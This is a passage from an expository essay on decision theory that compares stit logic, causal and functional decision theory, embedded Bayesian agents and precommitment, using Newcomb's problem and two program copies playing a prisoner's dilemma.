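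Bartha's worst-case ranking doesn't break the tie, because it applies only when neither choice weakly dominates the other. Here there are no pairs to compare, so each of Left's choices trivially weakly dominates the other. Dropping independence therefore removes the argument for defecting without providing one for cooperating.

To get a recommendation, we have to stop treating Right's output as part of the background. When a gambler tosses a coin only if she accepts the bet, Bartha gives each result a chance conditional on her act instead of counting the toss as a state. If we do the same with Right's output, Right cooperates with chance 1 given that Left does. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1. But Bartha's method is for processes that the agent starts, and Left doesn't start Right's program. We have to know what depends on what before we can decide where Right's output belongs,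 and the tree with two histories doesn't contain that information.

Sergot illustrates the gap with two stories. In the first, someone on a high building may jump, and if they do, an onlooker may scream. In the second, a scream always makes the person jump, though they may also jump without one. Both stories allow the same three outcomes: a jump with a scream, a jump without one, or neither. They therefore have the same stit model, although the scream depends on the jump in the first story and the jump depends on the scream in the second. Sergot concludes that stit doesn't represent causal dependence.

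He suggests dividing the model into successive steps, with independence at each branching point. This works for the jumper and the onlooker because one of them acts first. But neither copy acts first or responds to the other; both run a program that somebody wrote earlier.

The copies resemble two distant coins that always land the same way. Left's fork is local, since we can describe its two continuations without mentioning the other room, and so is Right's. The rule that both forks go the same way constrains which steps can belong to the same history, and isn't part of either fork. The quantum correlations that branching theorists call funny business are constraints of the same kind, but here we know why the copies agree. An agent that understands the explanation may want to use it when choosing.

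### Three places to intervene

One way to use it is to put the shared program into a causal model. In a 2009 LessWrong post, *Decision theory*, Salamon compared three ways of doing this with Judea Pearl's causal networks. Each node in such a network is a variable, and arrows run to it from the variables that directly influence it. As with Sjölander's equations, we evaluate a change by setting one variable, ignoring the arrows that lead into it, and recomputing every variable downstream of it.

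An agent that evaluates its options in this way has to decide which node to set. Salamon considers three:

- The action. The prediction isn't downstream of it, so the agent takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.
- The agent's innards, meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. The predictor scanned this circuitry, so the prediction is downstream of it, and the agent takes one box.
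- The output of the computation that the agent carries out. The prediction is downstream again, because the predictor worked out the same computation, so the agent takes one box.

The copies case separates the second from the third. Left's circuitry has no physical effect on what happens in Right's room. If Left sets its own circuitry and gives Right a fixed probability p of cooperating, then cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, so defecting is always better. But if Left sets the output of the computation, the output changes in both rooms, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

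A reply under the post points out that each method requires the agent to treat the node it sets as uncorrelated with everything except that node's effects. Choosing a node therefore means making another independence assumption, and the three methods differ in how much they exempt from it.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares later developed, intervenes on the computation. Let F be the function that the agent's decision procedure computes, and x its input. The value of an output *a* is

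U(a) = E(V | do(F(x) = a))

Here V is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and "do" means setting F(x) to *a* and recomputing everything that depends on it. Both copies compute F(x), so U is 3 for "cooperate" and 1 for "defect".

The theory doesn't recommend cooperating with everyone. Suppose Left thinks there is a probability r that the other room holds a copy, and that otherwise it holds a program that always defects. Cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1, so Left should cooperate only if r is more than one third.

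Not every correlation counts, either. One commenter on Salamon's post imagines a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on each player's forehead. A red dot goes with a brain defect that makes people take one box, and a blue dot goes with a healthy brain. The predictor may have a perfect record, but the dot isn't downstream of any of Salamon's three nodes, so on all three methods the player takes both boxes. An evidential agent that didn't know the colour of its dot might take one box, because that would be good news about the dot.

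Setting F(x) to a value it doesn't have requires a logical counterfactual, which raises the difficulties already described. We also need to know which events depend on F(x). The answer is obvious for exact copies, but less so for a program that somebody else wrote in another language, or one that agrees with F on this input and differs on others.

Another commenter on the post objects to positing a single abstract computation behind both programs, comparing it to explaining why two plants look alike by saying that both are instances of one ideal plant. The commenter would rather relate the two physical processes directly, and adds that we can't always find out whether two programs give the same results. The second point is a practical problem for the theory, since whoever draws the network has to decide which programs share a node.

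### Which universe am I in?

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids drawing the network by having the agent learn what its own actions are evidence of. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to different environments, and its own policy isn't part of any of them. The agents in this framework assign probabilities to universes. A universe λ specifies how likely each action of the agent is, as well as how likely each observation is. The agent updates these probabilities when it acts and also when it observes something. Leaving out its past experience, the probability of universe λ given action *a* is

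w(λ | a) = w(λ) · λ(a) / ρ(a)

where w(λ) is its probability beforehand, λ(a) is how likely λ makes the action, and ρ(a) is the average of λ(a) over all universes, weighted by w. To evaluate an action it hasn't taken, perhaps one it hardly ever takes, the agent first updates as if it had taken it, and then predicts what would follow. Considering a different action therefore changes which universe it believes it is in.

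Suppose the copies play a single round and have a random element, so the same program can give different outputs. Left thinks two universes are equally likely. In the first, each copy cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, each cooperates with probability 0.1.

If Left considers cooperating, the first universe rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. The probability that Right cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If Left considers defecting, the first universe falls to 0.1, and the probability that Right cooperates is 0.18:

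Cooperate: 3 × 0.82 = 2.46

Defect: 5 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.82 = 1.72

So Left cooperates. A causal agent would update only on what it observes, so it would put the probability that Right cooperates at 0.5 in both calculations. Cooperating would then be worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

Within each universe, the copies' random elements are independent and all four joint outcomes are possible, as stit theory requires. The connection between the copies comes entirely from Left's uncertainty about which universe it is in. The paper calls this dependence informational rather than causal.

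Suppose Left instead gave equal probability to four universes, one for each combination in which Left and Right are each mostly cooperative or mostly defecting. Its own action would be no evidence about Right, and it would defect. More generally, the paper proves that for universes in which every action and observation always has nonzero probability, an agent whose prior treats its own policy and its environment as independent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

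The case for cooperating therefore depends on the prior. The framework's most ambitious version uses a prior that gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. One program running in two rooms has a shorter description than two unrelated programs, so universes with copies get more weight. The paper proves that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will correctly estimate how similar another program is to itself.

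To avoid actions with probability zero, the paper requires what it calls a grain of uncertainty, and notes that one universe where everything happens at random is enough to provide it. But such a universe can distort the comparison between actions. Suppose Left is 99 per cent confident of a universe where both copies always defect, and gives the other 1 per cent to a universe where both flip fair coins. If Left cooperates, the first universe is ruled out, so Right seems to have a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 1.5, while defecting is worth about 1.01. Left would cooperate only because the only universe where it ever cooperates is random. The agent that judged turning right by what cosmic rays do to its circuits had a similar problem.

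### The embedded equilibrium

In game theory, agents are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them would do better by changing its policy, assuming the others' policies would stay the same. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to defect.

The framework introduces two counterparts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and about how its choices correlate with the others'. The agents' experiences must also fit those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is optimal given how similar the agents really are, and all agents evaluate a change of policy in the same way. Two copies that both cooperate can be in an embedded equilibrium, because neither expects the other to keep cooperating if it defects itself.

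The main theorem about these equilibria concerns repeated games in which each player sees all past moves and knows their own payoffs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that ordinary Bayesian agents in such games eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each agent gives the truth some weight in its prior. Under the corresponding condition, embedded agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which their predictions about the actual course of play are arbitrarily close to correct. Under further conditions, they also approach an embedded equilibrium. In more general settings, where agents see only part of what happens, the paper proves that they converge to a weaker, correlated version of the subjective equilibrium.

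None of this guarantees cooperation. An agent whose prior contains no similarities plays as an ordinary agent would, and even an agent that allows for similarity can come to defect. If Left gave the mostly cooperative universe a probability of only 0.01, cooperating would be worth 0.5 and defecting about 1.4.

Experience may not correct such a belief either, because an agent only observes what follows the actions it takes. The paper describes an ordinary Bayesian agent that is convinced any change of policy would be disastrous, so it never makes one and never learns it is wrong. The paper also acknowledges that even the embedded equilibrium, which doesn't rely on private beliefs, needs an assumption about how to evaluate counterfactuals. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that such agents can learn to predict one another, but it doesn't show that they are right about what would happen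 if they acted differently.

### Branching earlier

A causal decision theorist can accept that it is better to be a one-boxer or a cooperator without using any of these conditionals. On this view, the tree for Newcomb's problem starts too late and should include an earlier moment, before the predictor examines the player, when she adopts a policy. Adopting one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and adopting two-boxing $11,000. These are the same figures as in the evidential calculation, but here they hold because her choice of policy causally affects the prediction.

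The copies case works the same way. Suppose a program will play tomorrow against a copy of itself made tonight, and it can fix today how it will play. Only one agent is choosing, so the question of independence doesn't arise. If the program fixes on cooperation, each copy gets a payoff of 3; otherwise each gets 1. On Horty's ranking, the program ought to fix on cooperation.

It can do better still with a conditional policy. Suppose that a fraction r of its opponents will be copies and the rest will always defect:

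| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3r |
| Cooperate only with copies | 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r |

The last policy is best whenever the opponents include both copies and non-copies, but the program must be able to recognise its copies.

The policy also has to be binding. If the copies can reconsider when they play, each has its own fork, and by causal reasoning it should defect. A binding policy leaves them no choice to make at that point. A program may be able to bind itself by rewriting its code, whereas a person has to rely on resolve or habit.

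Some defenders of this approach recommend making one general commitment instead of many particular ones. The agent commits to doing, from now on, whatever it would have been best to have committed itself to. The resulting behaviour is very close to what functional decision theory recommends, but the justification is different. The agent only has to think that making the general commitment was a good idea at the time, not that its choice affects a past prediction.

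The difference is clearest in a case from William MacAskill, in which a player must take one of two boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. Taking the left box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected her to go right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends going left, since an agent whose computation returns "left" almost never finds a bomb.

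Many people consider this absurd. A causal theorist can say that committing beforehand to going left may have been rational, when the risk of dying was minute, but that going left is still a terrible act once the agent sees the bomb. This seems a more natural description of the case, because it lets us judge the policy and the act separately.

But an earlier branch doesn't help if the copies already exist. Suppose somebody copied the program yesterday, and both copies first consider committing today. Each will commit if and only if the other does. Committing to cooperate gets 3 if the other also commits and 0 if it doesn't, while staying free to defect gets 5 if the other commits and 1 if it doesn't. This is the original dilemma again, and if we treat the two choices as independent, neither copy will commit. Similarly, a commitment made today can't influence a predictor who examined the player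 last week.

We could move the branch back to before the copying, but the program may not have been able to adopt a policy then, and the programmer who chose one for it may have had different goals. There may also be no common starting point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that agents can become similar by independently finding the same solution to a problem. If two strangers' programs came to reason alike this way, no earlier choice by one agent settled what both would do.
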